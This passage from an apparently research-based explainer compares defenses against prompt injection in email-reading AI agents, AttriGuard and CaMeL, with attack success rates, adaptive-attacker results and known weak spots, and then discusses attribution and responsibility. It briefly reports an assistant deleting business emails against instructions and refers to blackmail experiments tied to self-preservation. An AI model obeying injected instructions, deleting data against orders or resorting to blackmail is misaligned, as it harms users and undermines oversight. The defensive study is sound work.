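| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 17% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
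| Tasks completed without attacks | 58% | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| Average time per task | 11 s | 32 s | 14 s | 41 s |

Gemini completed nine more tasks, and Llama completed five fewer. CaMeL, a defense that plans without seeing outside content, also stopped every attack but completed only 38% of the tasks with Gemini.

In a harder test, an automated attacker could study AttriGuard and make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against the three rival defenses tested on each model, it succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases with Gemini and 25% to 56% with Llama. Allowing 500 attempts did not raise its success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini. This is good evidence that testing the cause of an action generalizes better than looking for suspicious text, although the sample is small and the models are now old.

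The remaining attacks succeeded because the injected goal looked like a reasonable part of the user's task. AttriGuard has a similar difficulty when the user hands control to outside content, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. He and colleagues excluded cases of full delegation from the benchmark, so the 0% figure does not cover them. AttriGuard is also weaker on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. With the defense, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which required up to 18 tool calls.

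A blocked call is a useful lead for an investigator. But AttriGuard rewrites all the outside content at once, so if the assistant read 30 emails, the result does not show which one contained the instruction. Replacing the emails one at a time would show this.

### Tracing content without running the model again

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence an agent writes with the documents the agent received, but doesn't test whether a document caused the sentence. For each document, the program finds the stretch of words that best matches the sentence, then compares the embeddings of the two. It treats the document with the most similar stretch as the likely source and assigns any remaining confidence to the model's own knowledge. The program runs alongside the agent and makes no extra calls to the agent's model.

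The method was tested on answers to ten Chinese questions, regenerated by three models. It identified the correct type of source (the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of the sentences and took 12 to 15 seconds. Comparing each answer sentence with every input sentence identified the correct type for only 41% to 57% and took more than 200 seconds. A web page can contain thousands of sentences and a user's prompt only two or three, so an accidental match with the page is much more likely than one with the prompt. The test was small, and the reference labels came from another model's answers to the same questions.

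Hou and colleagues mention an incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after compaction removed the instruction "do not delete". To prevent such losses, their system summarizes only documents that recent outputs no longer draw on and always keeps the user's instructions word for word.

The same incident shows how matching content differs from measuring influence. An agent that obeys "do not delete" may never write anything resembling that rule. Suppose it deletes emails 1% of the time with the rule and 30% without it. The rule's realized gain over deletion is 0.45 bits, but LMLineage may have no output sentence to match. If the rule came from a retrieved policy document instead of the user, the system could treat the document as unused and compress it.

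Conversely, a sentence can match a document that made no difference because the model would have stated the same fact without it. LMLineage is better suited to tracing where an account number or a quotation came from across many logs. An investigator can then use replacement on the few actions that need a causal explanation.

### Influence and responsibility

A unit can strongly influence an action even when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a customer's truthful complaint may be the main reason an agent issues a refund. Responsibility also depends on who had authority, what they could have foreseen and what they were supposed to prevent. In the example, the email containing the instruction had the largest measured effect, but the company may share the blame for letting an assistant that reads strangers' emails send private messages without approval.

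The scores also depend on facts that have nothing to do with anyone's conduct. The instructing email's realized gain was 1.82 bits when one email in ten contained an instruction and 3.42 bits when only one in a thousand did. The attacker's text and the assistant's response were the same in both cases, so it would make little sense to call the attacker almost twice as guilty in the second. Dividing the scores into shares with Shapley values doesn't solve this problem, because a unit with half the total gain still doesn't carry half the blame.

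The scores also cannot identify a missing safeguard, because they rank only text that was in the context. Suppose the system prompt should have prohibited forwarding to outside addresses but did not. An investigator can add the rule and run the model again. If the probability of forwarding falls from 0.75 to 0.05, the omission mattered.

Influence also does not prove a motive. The assistant might forward the message because it mistakes the email for a request from its user, or because it follows any instruction it reads. Both explanations predict the same action probabilities in the recorded context, and so the same information gain. They predict different behavior if the email clearly comes from a stranger, so the investigator can test that case. The model's own explanation would not settle the question, because statements about self-preservation had little measured effect in the blackmail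 experiments.

The scores narrow down where to look in an audit, though they don't establish blame or motive. In the sample entry, they reduce 40 possible influences to one email. The security team can predict from the scores that blocking this email would cut forwarding from 75% to about 2%, and then test that prediction. The team can also look for the same text in other inboxes and find out why the email could reach the forwarding tool. Whoever assigns responsibility can then start from a tested account of what changed the assistant's behavior. A report that stops at the ranking may be of little use, and could even distract readers from decisions that never appeared in the prompt.
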